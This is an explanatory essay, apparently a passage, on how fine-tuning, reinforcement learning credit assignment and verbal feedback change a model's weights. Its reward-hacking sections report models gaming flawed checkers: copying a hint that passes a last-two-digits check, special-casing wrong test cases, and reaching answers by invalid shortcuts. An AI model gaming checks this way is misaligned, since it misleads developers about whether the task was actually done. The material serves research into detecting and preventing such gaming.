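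Now suppose the model stores the rate in grams, as 0.015, and multiplies by 1,000 at the end. It gives the same answers as before, but this time the correction leaves the factor at 2.2 and lowers the rate to about 0.0068 grams, or 6.8 mg. The correction changed the wrong mechanism, as in the original example. The two models differ only in the unit in which they store the rate.

In larger networks, too, one can often multiply the weights of one layer by a number and divide those of the next layer by it without changing any output. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that when this is possible, training with very small steps conserves a quantity like $w_1^2 - w_2^2$. The same symmetry appears in self-attention, the kind of attention that language models use.

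Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) show in *Get rich quick* that, in small networks trained from scratch, the relative size of the layers at the start and any difference in their learning rates together determine whether the earlier or later layers learn faster. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that, in a simple two-layer network, an initial imbalance between the layers also persists throughout fine-tuning and influences which solution the network reaches.

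The *learning rate*, which sets the size of each step, also affects the result. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) analysed the two-weight network exactly. If the learning rate is $a$ and the output is wrong by $r$, one step multiplies $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ by $1 - a^2r^2$. Unless the steps are extremely large, this brings the two weights closer in size.

Most language models use *adaptive* optimizers such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step according to the recent history of its gradients. As a rough approximation, one can let both weights move by equal amounts. Developers can also freeze some weights or mask their gradients, so that only the rest can change. These choices lead to different final weights in the example:

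| How training proceeds | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small steps | 1.19 | 2.53 | 3 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 1.22 | 2.46 | 3 |
| Learning rate 0.2 | 1.44 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Equal changes to both weights | 1.30 | 2.30 | 3 |
| $w_1$ frozen | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3 |
| $w_2$ frozen | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3 |

Only the last two rows can be an exact repair, and one must already know which weight was at fault to choose between them.

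Which weights a correction changes also depends on the features the network has already learned. A weight's gradient is zero when the unit feeding into it is inactive, so a correction works through the features that are active on the corrected inputs. If a dose model has no feature for "this rate is per kilogram", the right repair requires learning one, while lowering the stored rate only requires changing weights already in use. How readily new features form also varies. Kunin and colleagues distinguish *lazy* training, in which a network's internal features hardly change, from *rich* training, in which it learns new ones.

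### Training only some of the layers

Freezing layers can help if the fault is confined to one part of the network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained each network on a large set of images, then fine-tuned it on a small set that differed in a particular way. In each run they changed one block of layers and froze the rest, and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole network.

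The best block depended on the kind of difference. The first block worked best for corrupted images. A middle block worked best when the categories stayed the same but contained new members, such as different kinds of vegetable. The last layer worked best when the relation between images and labels changed.

Lee and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole network with fine-tuning only its best block, which they found by trying each one and checking the results on held-out images. On corrupted versions of a standard set of small photographs, accuracy was 52.6% before fine-tuning, 79.9% after fine-tuning the whole network and 82.8% after fine-tuning only the best block. When they reversed the numbering of ten categories, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on, fine-tuning the whole network reached 85.9% and fine-tuning only the best block reached 93.8%. Across seven datasets, the advantage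 of fine-tuning only the best block ranged from 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

They also proved that full fine-tuning can do worse than tuning only the first layer in an idealized two-layer network with little data. If the new inputs vary in ways the network has not seen before, the first layer can learn to handle them while the last layer stays the same. Full fine-tuning also changes the last layer, which can make the network's answers worse on inputs missing from the small training set. Much as in the two-weight example, the correction partly changes something that was already working, which makes other cases worse.

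Lee and colleagues then created faults themselves by adding random noise to one part of a working network. This is a rare experiment in which the researchers know exactly which part is at fault. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly after they retrained different parts:

| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
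|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part always restored accuracy to about 92%. Retraining a different part usually left accuracy far below that, so an undamaged part often can't compensate for a damaged one. But when the last layer was damaged, retraining block 3 worked just as well. The undamaged block had adapted to a noisy last layer, which can't be detected from accuracy alone.

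### Whether gradients can locate a fault

One result from the noise experiment suggests that gradients contain some information about fault. Lee and colleagues divided the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights, and let layers with a higher ratio learn faster. The ratio was higher in the damaged part than elsewhere, and the method reached at least 92% accuracy in all four cases. But heavy noise in one block is an unusually large and concentrated fault. In the two-weight example, the same ratio is 4.5 for $w_1$ and 2 for $w_2$, whichever one is wrong.

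Ordinary errors seem harder to trace. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) ranked the seven layer groups of a small image classifier by the size of their gradients on the 453 test images it misclassified. An earlier version of the paper had claimed that such a ranking shows which layers to repair. Pasichnyk checked this by retraining every set of three groups. The set of the three highest-ranked groups came 11th out of 35, which is no better than a random choice.

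The ranking was better at identifying bad choices than good ones. The worst choices mostly involved layers with small gradients, and the very worst added a net 20 errors. The best choice removed a net total of only 18, so these are small effects in a small network. Nobody has run such an exhaustive comparison on a large language model.

More recent work on robots supports the idea that different changes call for repairs in different places. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They fine-tuned each region of a model separately and measured how far its weights moved. The vision region moved most when the scene looked different, and the language region moved most when the instructions had new wording. Unfamiliar objects led to large changes in both the vision region and the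 region that produces movements. This pattern held in all five models. But the researchers warn that a large region may move a lot because it is compensating for errors that arise elsewhere.

They also developed a way to estimate each region's needs from ten unlabelled observations, and gave regions with greater needs larger LoRA add-ons. They then trained on a real robot arm with 20 examples of each change. After a change in lighting, full fine-tuning succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts in the training scene but only 9 of 30 in a new scene. The targeted method succeeded in 27 attempts in the training scene and 23 in the new one.

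Part of the difference may come from training far fewer weights, which reduces overfitting. But the location of those weights also matters. With reworded instructions, the targeted method succeeded 21 times in the training scene and 16 times in the new one. Spreading a similar number of trainable weights evenly across the network gave 7 successes in the training scene and 1 in the new one.

Training only one region of a model can also fail when several parts need to change. Syed and colleagues changed the appearance, layout, objects and instructions together in a simulation, and gave one version of each model trainable weights only in its most affected region. All five models did worse than with the same number of trainable weights spread evenly. In the largest model, success rates were 56.1% with one region, 62.4% with an even spread and 73.4% with the targeted method.

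### When more data removes the ambiguity

If the training examples are varied enough, a network that has compensated for a fault instead of fixing it should eventually get some of them wrong, and training will then push it towards a better repair. This works if the examples include cases where the possible repairs give different answers. In the two-weight example, suppose $w_1$ is at fault and the training data also include the second task, whose correct answer is 3. Then the only solution is $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$.

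More examples of the first task would not help. If the network multiplies an input $x$ by both weights, its output is $w_1 w_2 x$, and fitting even a million inputs requires only that $w_1 w_2 = 3$. The self-play study by Chauhan and colleagues had a similar problem, because almost none of its many "at most" tasks could distinguish the true reading from the replacement rule.

Variety can also help because every task that uses a faulty shared weight contributes to correcting it. Suppose ten tasks share $w_1 = 2$, and each has its own second weight of 3. All ten answers are 6 and should be 3. All ten tasks contribute to the gradient for $w_1$, while only one task contributes to the gradient for each second weight. With very small steps, training ends with $w_1$ near 1.02 and the ten other weights near 2.95. If $w_1$ was at fault, this is a much better repair than the one from a single task.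 This is a further reason, besides simplicity, to expect corrections that cover forty drugs to repair a shared unit error. But if the ten separate weights were at fault, the update would be the same, and nearly all of the change would be made to $w_1$, which was correct.

Lee and colleagues found that training only the first block on corrupted images had less of an advantage as the number of training images grew, and they expect training more layers to work better when data is plentiful. More data is not always enough, because the trainable weights must be able to make the right repair. In their two-layer analysis, some input distortions leave an error that no change to the last layer can remove, even with unlimited data.

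Even a complete set of examples for one task does not determine every weight, because scaling one layer up and another down can leave all the answers unchanged. This is harmless until another task uses one of those layers without the other. For a widely used language model, developers can't list all the tasks that share a given layer, so they can't be sure their examples cover the ones a correction might damage.

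## Rewards for outcomes and the reasoning they reinforce

In reinforcement learning, the gradients usually come from one score for a whole answer, which can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average per problem in a 2025 mathematics competition. Backpropagation can calculate how each weight affects the probability of each token, but it doesn't identify which of the 23,000 tokens made the answer right or wrong, so the training procedure needs a separate way to determine that.

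### How one reward reaches every token

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens. The reward $R(y)$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with weights $\theta$ produces the answer with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so its average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$. The weights affect $J$ only through these probabilities, which gives

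$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second step uses $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ to turn the sum over all possible answers into an average over answers the model writes, which developers can estimate by sampling.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

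$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and the *advantage* $A$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the model's average reward on that question. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. A positive advantage makes the token more probable in that context, and a negative one makes it less probable.

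The most widely used method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), according to Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

This formula doesn't depend on the position $t$, so every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage. If four of eight answers succeed, both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are 0.5, so every token of a successful answer gets +1 and every token of a failed one gets −1. Training therefore penalizes the sound steps in a failed answer as much as the mistake that spoiled it, and it rewards any mistake in a successful answer as much as the sound steps.

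### When a flawed step earns credit

Suppose a model sometimes opens its answer with a flawed step. Half of all its answers succeed, and the flawed step occurs in 40% of the successes and 20% of the failures. In 100 answers to the same question, the counts are:

| First step | Successes (+1) | Failures (−1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Sound | 30 | 40 | 43% |

The average push on the flawed step is

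$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times (+1) + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (-1) = +0.1,$$

so training makes the flawed step more common. The ten failures that contain it do count against it, but the twenty successes outweigh them.

A flawed step can raise the success rate if a second error cancels it. Suppose the dose model now writes out its working and often recalls the drug's rate as 6.8 mg per kg instead of 15. If it also multiplies by the weight in pounds (44) instead of kilograms (20), it gets about 300 mg, which is right. If it uses kilograms, it gets 136 mg, which is wrong. Rewarding correct doses then strengthens both errors. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) likewise warns that a model may keep earning rewards while systematically relying on wrong intermediate steps.

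Averaging over many answers removes some misplaced credit. If a useless remark appears equally often in successes and failures, training reinforces it as often as it discourages it. These effects may not cancel out with only eight answers, but the relative imbalance shrinks as the number of answers grows.

Averaging can also keep training from reinforcing a remark that is more common in successes only because a good earlier step tends to lead to it. The model chooses each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so among answers with the same beginning, those with the remark succeed no more often than those without it. The policy gradient effectively compares these answers. It raises the remark's probability when a rewarded answer contains it and lowers it when a rewarded answer leaves it out, and these changes average to zero.

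But averaging over more samples does not remove credit from a flawed step that actually raises the chance of reward, given how the model continues. In the example, answers that open with the flawed step succeed 67% of the time, and sampling a million more would only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

Models often reach correct answers through dubious reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to hard science and mathematics problems for invalid shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking only that it fits. Across leading models, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers scored as correct relied on such shortcuts, including 21% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 11% for Kimi K3. The automatic judge used to produce these figures agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions and caught only 61% of the shortcuts the experts found, so the true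 shares may be higher.

Some of these shortcuts are not errors in the ordinary sense. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes and tried numbers near 200,162 until a set matched. This method finds the right primes, but rewarding it would strengthen searching instead of the number theory the problem was meant to test. Ren and colleagues studied finished models, so their figures show how often such reasoning would earn reward, not how much training strengthens it.

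### Rewards from a flawed checker

The checker may also accept wrong answers. A program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. Earning reward through a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task is called *reward hacking*. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed what happens when a fixed checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

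Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model gives a correct answer, $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and $p = p_G + p_H$ the total probability of acceptance. The average reward is simply $p$, however it divides between the two. In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct answer, one cheating answer and one that the checker rejects, and training can adjust each one's score separately. With very small steps, the policy gradient gives

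$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)\,(p_H - p_G).$$

Whichever kind of accepted answer is already more common grows faster. If the model starts with 20% correct answers and 10% cheating ones, the correct ones pull ahead. With the percentages swapped, cheating pulls ahead and eventually displaces the correct answers. In both cases, both kinds of answer increase at first, and the reward rises throughout.

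In a real network, different answers share weights, so a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour cheating even more. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. Cheating can then make up a growing share of accepted answers even when it starts in the minority. In one of their simulations, the number of correct answers rose throughout the run when cheating made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when it made up 30%, and fell throughout when it made up 50%.

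They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The reward program checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the program would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Training had made the model copy the hint more often and apply the rules less often.

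A developer who saw only the rewards would have taken this for a success. Moya and colleagues prove that more detailed logs of the same training would not help. If copying the hint really were the right answer, the checker would still give the same verdicts, so training would run the same way and leave the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and weights. No program that reads only this record can distinguish the two cases.

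Independent audits of the answers add the missing information. When the researchers used audits to make the cheating answers less likely, and removed the part of that correction that would have slowed the rise in acceptance, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. These results are encouraging, but the audits in this experiment were always right, and the cheating took one simple form.

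### Cheating after training on honest answers

Cheating can increase even when every answer used in training is honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers but include a test whose expected answer for 10, 20 and 0 is 20. A program can pass that test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating.

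The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and said it would not be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, the model cheated in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, used another language model to filter out any remaining cheating, and checked the results by hand. This left 146 examples, each with written reasoning followed by an honest program.

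They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, once with the original prompt included and once with only the prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated less than before when trained with the prompt, but significantly more when trained without it. In the second case, it cheated nearly as often as a model trained entirely on cheating answers. A commenter objected that this comparison is misleading because the training examples for the model trained on cheating answers still included the prompt that encouraged cheating, so it may have learned mainly to follow that instruction.

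The extra cheating most likely came from the reasoning that preceded the honest programs. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was incorrect in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect test, decided to "implement the correct logic first", and wrote an honest program.

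Removing the prompt could matter because it changes how often the model would take a given step on its own. In supervised training, the average push on a step is how often it appears in the examples minus how often the model would take it on its own in the same context. Suppose the model states an intention to pass the tests in 32% of the examples, but would do so in only 10% of its answers without the prompt (an invented figure). The push is then +0.22, and the model will write such thoughts more often. The honest programs push in the other direction, but a model that rarely cheated without the prompt would learn little from them.

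Results for other models fit this explanation. The researchers trained three more OpenAI models on the same honest answers from GPT-4o-mini, again without the prompt. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated at high rates before this training. All the models still cheated more than they did after training with the prompt left in. These results also count against a purely *subliminal* effect, in which the examples pass on a trait through patterns unrelated to their visible content. The researchers expected such an effect only in models with the same base as GPT-4o-mini. Subliminal transfer may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini itself, where cheating rose the most.

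The researchers did not test training on the honest programs without the reasoning. If the reasoning caused the increase in cheating, this training should not raise it. Several commenters suggested this control, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. They also hadn't tried rewriting the reasoning to remove the thoughts about tests.

The experiment also samples answers with one prompt and trains on them with another, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning normally uses the same prompt for both. ariana_azarbal and colleagues write that this mismatch is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that reversing the contrast between the prompts can reduce such misbehaviour.

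### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, took the result as support for a view he had defended since 2022, that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. On this view, a model's behavior after training depends on both which actions earned reward and why the model took them.

A reply headed *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* separates two easily confused claims. The first is that the reasoning a model writes before its answer affects its later behavior, and the second is that the internal cause of that reasoning does too. The experiment tested only the first claim. The researchers changed which thoughts appeared in the training examples, but they did not compare identical text produced by different internal processes.

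The claim about internal computation is harder to support, because the policy gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same tokens more probable. Suppose a token's score is $w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$, where two mechanisms supply the activations $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 3$, and the weights are $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The first mechanism contributes 2 to the score and the second only 0.3, so the first is the main reason the model wrote the token. But the gradient of the score is 1 for $w_1$ and 3 for $w_2$. One step of size 0.1 raises the first contribution from 2 to 2.1 and the second from 0.3 to 1.2, so the reward mostly strengthens the mechanism that had contributed little to the score.

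This example leaves out the weights that compute $a_1$ and $a_2$. The gradients for those weights are scaled by $w_1$ and $w_2$, so they are much larger for the first mechanism, as Turner's view would predict. Which effect is greater depends on the network. Reward tends to reinforce computations that were active at the time, but it can also increase the influence of others that were active for unrelated reasons. To test the claim about internal computation directly, researchers would need two models that write the same text for different internal reasons. They could train both on the same rewarded answers and compare how they behave on new problems.

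The written reasoning may also have little influence on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured how much the reasoning tokens affect the final answer, and whether a checker could reach the answer from the reasoning alone. They conclude that rewarding outcomes guarantees neither. If a model mostly computes its answer without using the text, rewarding the text may not strengthen the mechanism that found the answer.

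Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked inside 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, as it trained on rewards for correct answers. On school arithmetic problems, its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the share it solved at least once rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or about three more of the 128 problems tested. The model could therefore solve nearly all of the problems occasionally before this training, which made it somewhat more likely to succeed on the first try.

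The researchers also planted mistakes in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect them from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 for this kind of mistake across all 13 versions, a range small enough to be noise. The scores varied just as little for two other kinds of mistake.

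A separate probe, used to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the reasoning steps. The method could therefore detect changes in the network, but it found them only at the final answer. Rewards seem to have changed this model's answers without making mistakes in its reasoning easier to detect from its activations.

The study covers one small model, one kind of problem and a gain of only 3.3 percentage points. The earliest version Bangera and Gupta examined had already trained for 200 steps, so they could have missed an initial change. The model might also have learned to use the same error signal better, and probes cannot detect that kind of change.

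### Finer credit for tokens and steps

Developers can give each token its own advantage instead of sharing one across the whole answer. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from the text before token $t$. As Li and colleagues explain, the ideal credit for the token is the change it makes to this probability:

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

These credits add up to the final reward minus the probability of success at the start. Suppose the dose model starts with a 50% chance of success. It writes down the correct rate of 15 mg per kg, which raises its chance to 80%, and then converts the weight to pounds, which lowers that chance to 10%. It then answers 660 mg, and the chance falls to zero. The credits are +0.3 for the rate, −0.7 for the conversion and −0.1 for the rest, which add up to −0.5. Under GRPO, if half the group's answers succeeded, every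 token in this response would get −1, including those that state the correct rate.

Nobody can observe $V_t$ directly, so the methods differ in how they estimate it. VinePPO has the model continue several times from an intermediate point and counts how many continuations succeed. This is simple but requires a lot of sampling. With eight continuations, the standard error can be as large as 18 percentage points, and the sampling has to be repeated at many points in every answer. Li and colleagues estimate that such methods require generating orders of magnitude more text.

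OPPO, the paper's own method, avoids the extra sampling by showing a model the right answer. If seeing the answer makes the model much less likely to write a particular token, the method treats that token as evidence of failure and updates its estimate of $V_t$ accordingly. Compared with GRPO and two other methods, OPPO improved accuracy by up to 6.0 percentage points on one mathematics competition and 5.2 on another. However, the model that scores the tokens may be the same one being trained. If it has a false belief about units, seeing the right answer might not make it any less likely to write its own faulty conversion.

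#### Restarting from a faulty step

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, asked a model to find the first wrong step in its own failed answer. The model then wrote four new continuations from just before that step. The update compared the four continuations with one another and changed only the probabilities of the new text.

They compared this method, SRPO, with ordinary GRPO and with restarts from random steps, allowing each method eight answers per problem. After training on 400 mathematics problems, SRPO scored best on 7 of 10 tests with one model and 6 of 10 with another. Random restarts did about as well as GRPO, so the benefit seems to come from choosing where to restart. On programming problems, SRPO learned two to three times as fast as either alternative.

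The results were uneven across tests. The larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 26.9% on physics questions after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO, although the SRPO score varied a great deal between runs. On Olympiad problems like those used in training, it scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO.

The models also often misjudged where they had gone wrong. On programming problems, Samanta and colleagues compared the steps the models chose to restart from with where a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, located the first error. About half of the restarts began at or before that error, and in 28.7% of these at least one of the four new continuations succeeded. The other half began after it, leaving it in place, and their success rate was 16.3%.

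A restart must also recreate the original situation. For a model that only writes text, restoring the text so far is nearly enough, but an agent that browses websites or edits files makes changes that the text may not record. Zhang proves that in such cases a log of actions and outcomes may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a hidden condition determines which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded run succeeds. The log would look the same whether switching to the other action would have helped or harmed. Restoring the exact situation and trying both actions would show which is true.

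#### Replacing the faulty step

Outcome rewards provide no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, because all the advantages are then zero. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in more than 80% of groups at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems. Their method has a model compare its failed attempt with a reference solution, find the first mistake and write a single replacement step.

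They tested the replacements on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each. When the model continued from its original mistake, it succeeded in 0.0713% of attempts and solved 29 problems at least once. Continuing from the replacement step raised these figures to 1.56% and 80 problems. Restarting just before the mistake without a replacement hardly helped (0.0726%), and replacements written without the reference solution reached only 0.171%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on information from outside the model.

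Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the text before each mistake plus the replacement step. In one comparison, the fine-tuned model solved 202 of 235 problems when the training examples stopped at the replacement step, but only 111 when they included the rest of the corrected solution. The researchers suggest that copying whole solutions leaves the model with less variety to explore during later reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the shorter examples scored nearly 14 percentage points higher than the original model on a test of 40 Olympiad-level problems. Part of this gain comes from the reinforcement learning, which the original model had not received.

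#### What finer credit leaves open

More precise credit does not help when a flawed step makes reward more likely. In the earlier example, the flawed first step raised the model's chance of success from 50% to 67%, so its ideal credit is +0.17. Training with a perfect estimate of $V_t$ would strengthen that step more reliably than GRPO does. These methods also cannot credit a step separately unless it appears in the text. If a model converts a weight internally and writes only "660 mg", they cannot separate the conversion from the rest of the calculation.

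Even if a method correctly traces the error to the line "20 kg is 44 pounds", the update only makes that line less probable. The model might learn to leave the weight in kilograms, but it could also learn to make the conversion internally without writing it down, or to avoid the line only in questions about this drug. Which of these it learns again depends on which of the model's weights the gradient changes and by how much.

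## Corrections given in words

Suppose a user asks a model for an email to a friend, and the draft begins, "Dear Mr Okafor, I am writing to enquire". The user replies, "That was too formal." A low reward would count against every token in the draft, while this comment criticizes only its formality. But gradient descent can't use the comment directly. It works by making particular text more or less probable, so the comment has to be turned into training text first.

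### Four routes from a comment to the weights

The simplest method is to train on a revised answer. The model reads its draft and the comment, writes a friendlier email, and then trains on that email as the response to the original request. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies worked this way and left the comment out of the training example. The model decides which words to change to fix the fault the user identified, and training then makes every token of the new email more probable, including those that have nothing to do with formality. If the new email is also shorter, the model may learn to write shorter emails.

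Developers can also keep the comment in view during training. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model to produce each answer $y$ from the request $x$ together with the comment $c$ that the answer had received. They maximize the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$, and the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y),$$

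where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ would attract comment $c$. Suppose 80% of a model's emails are stiff and 20% are friendly, and that users call 5% of the stiff ones and 90% of the friendly ones "nice and relaxed". With that comment in the prompt, the trained model writes a friendly email 82% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. With "too formal" in the prompt, it would favour stiff emails. The old habit is still available, and the comment in the prompt selects between the two.

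Luo and colleagues prefer this method to scores because a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos might both score 0.8. In their pilot experiments, the method matched or beat strong score-based methods, including GRPO. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to use comments may also learn to follow wrong ones.

Another option is to turn the comment into a *preference pair*, which contains the original answer $y^-$ and the revised answer $y^+$ and marks the revision as better. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

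$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. This quantity falls as the revision becomes more probable relative to the original. If both emails open with the same words, those words cancel out. Everything after the emails diverge affects the quantity, whether or not the comment was about it.

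Finally, developers can *distil* the correction by training the model to respond without a comment as it does after one, so that it writes the friendlier email at the first attempt. The table compares where each route locates the fault.

| Route | What the model trains on | What identifies the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Revised answer | The new answer | The comment and the model's rewrite |
| Comment in view | The old answer and its comment | The comment, once training has linked it to features of answers |
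| Preference pair | Both answers | Any difference between the two answers |
| Distillation | Scored answers written after the comment | The comment, the model's reading of it and the score |

In all four, the gradient determines which weights change, and the comment has no direct say in that.

### Distilling the response to a comment

Song and colleagues developed the distillation route because ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with comments mostly improved second attempts. In their method, the model answers question $x$, receives a comment and writes a second answer $y_1$. Training then treats $y_1$ as if the model had written it in response to the question alone. The update follows

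$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\big],$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the reward for the second answer and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average reward for the first answers in the group.

Subtracting the average score of the first answers, rather than the usual average of the second answers, lets the model keep learning when the comments are good. If a quarter of the first answers were right, each correct second answer gets an advantage of 0.75. With the second-answer average, if 95% of second answers are right, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no wrong answer. Every advantage in those groups is then zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

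Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the comment itself, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In both cases, the learner was Llama-3.1-8B and the comments came from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were right, with no comment available:

| Task | Before training | GRPO, no comments | GRPO, with comments | Distillation | Predicting comments |
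|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller and liar puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary-matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

The gains over ordinary reinforcement learning were very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. On the binary-matrix puzzles, ordinary training with comments was already enough.

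Distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The detail in the comments therefore helped, although a much larger commenter may also have passed on knowledge that the learner lacked. The researchers measured only answers, so the results don't show whether training repaired the mechanisms behind the original errors.

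### Comments applied where they don't belong

A user who tells a model "That was too formal" may mean emails to friends, all emails or everything the model writes. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found that existing methods for learning from such comments applied them far too widely. They collected 100 comments that each applied to only some requests, writing half themselves and generating the other half with GPT-4. One comment was to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation.

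Their method, C3PO, begins by having GPT-4 write three sets of prompts for each comment, except that the unrelated ones come from an existing collection. A request for a basic queue in Python is in scope. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near the scope but outside it, which makes it a neighbour case. A question about the Haitian revolution is unrelated. The model answers all of them, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the comment. Training minimizes

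$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope}).$$

The first term teaches the model to prefer its revised answers. The other two, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are ordinary supervised training on its original answers, which discourages it from changing them. The researchers generated 960 near-scope and 960 unrelated examples per comment and set some aside for testing.

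They tested the methods on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In the table, "adherence" is how much better the model followed the comment than before, on prompts where the comment applied. Its maximum is 1. "Spread" is the average size of the change on prompts where the comment did not apply.

| Method | Adherence | Spread |
|---|---|---|
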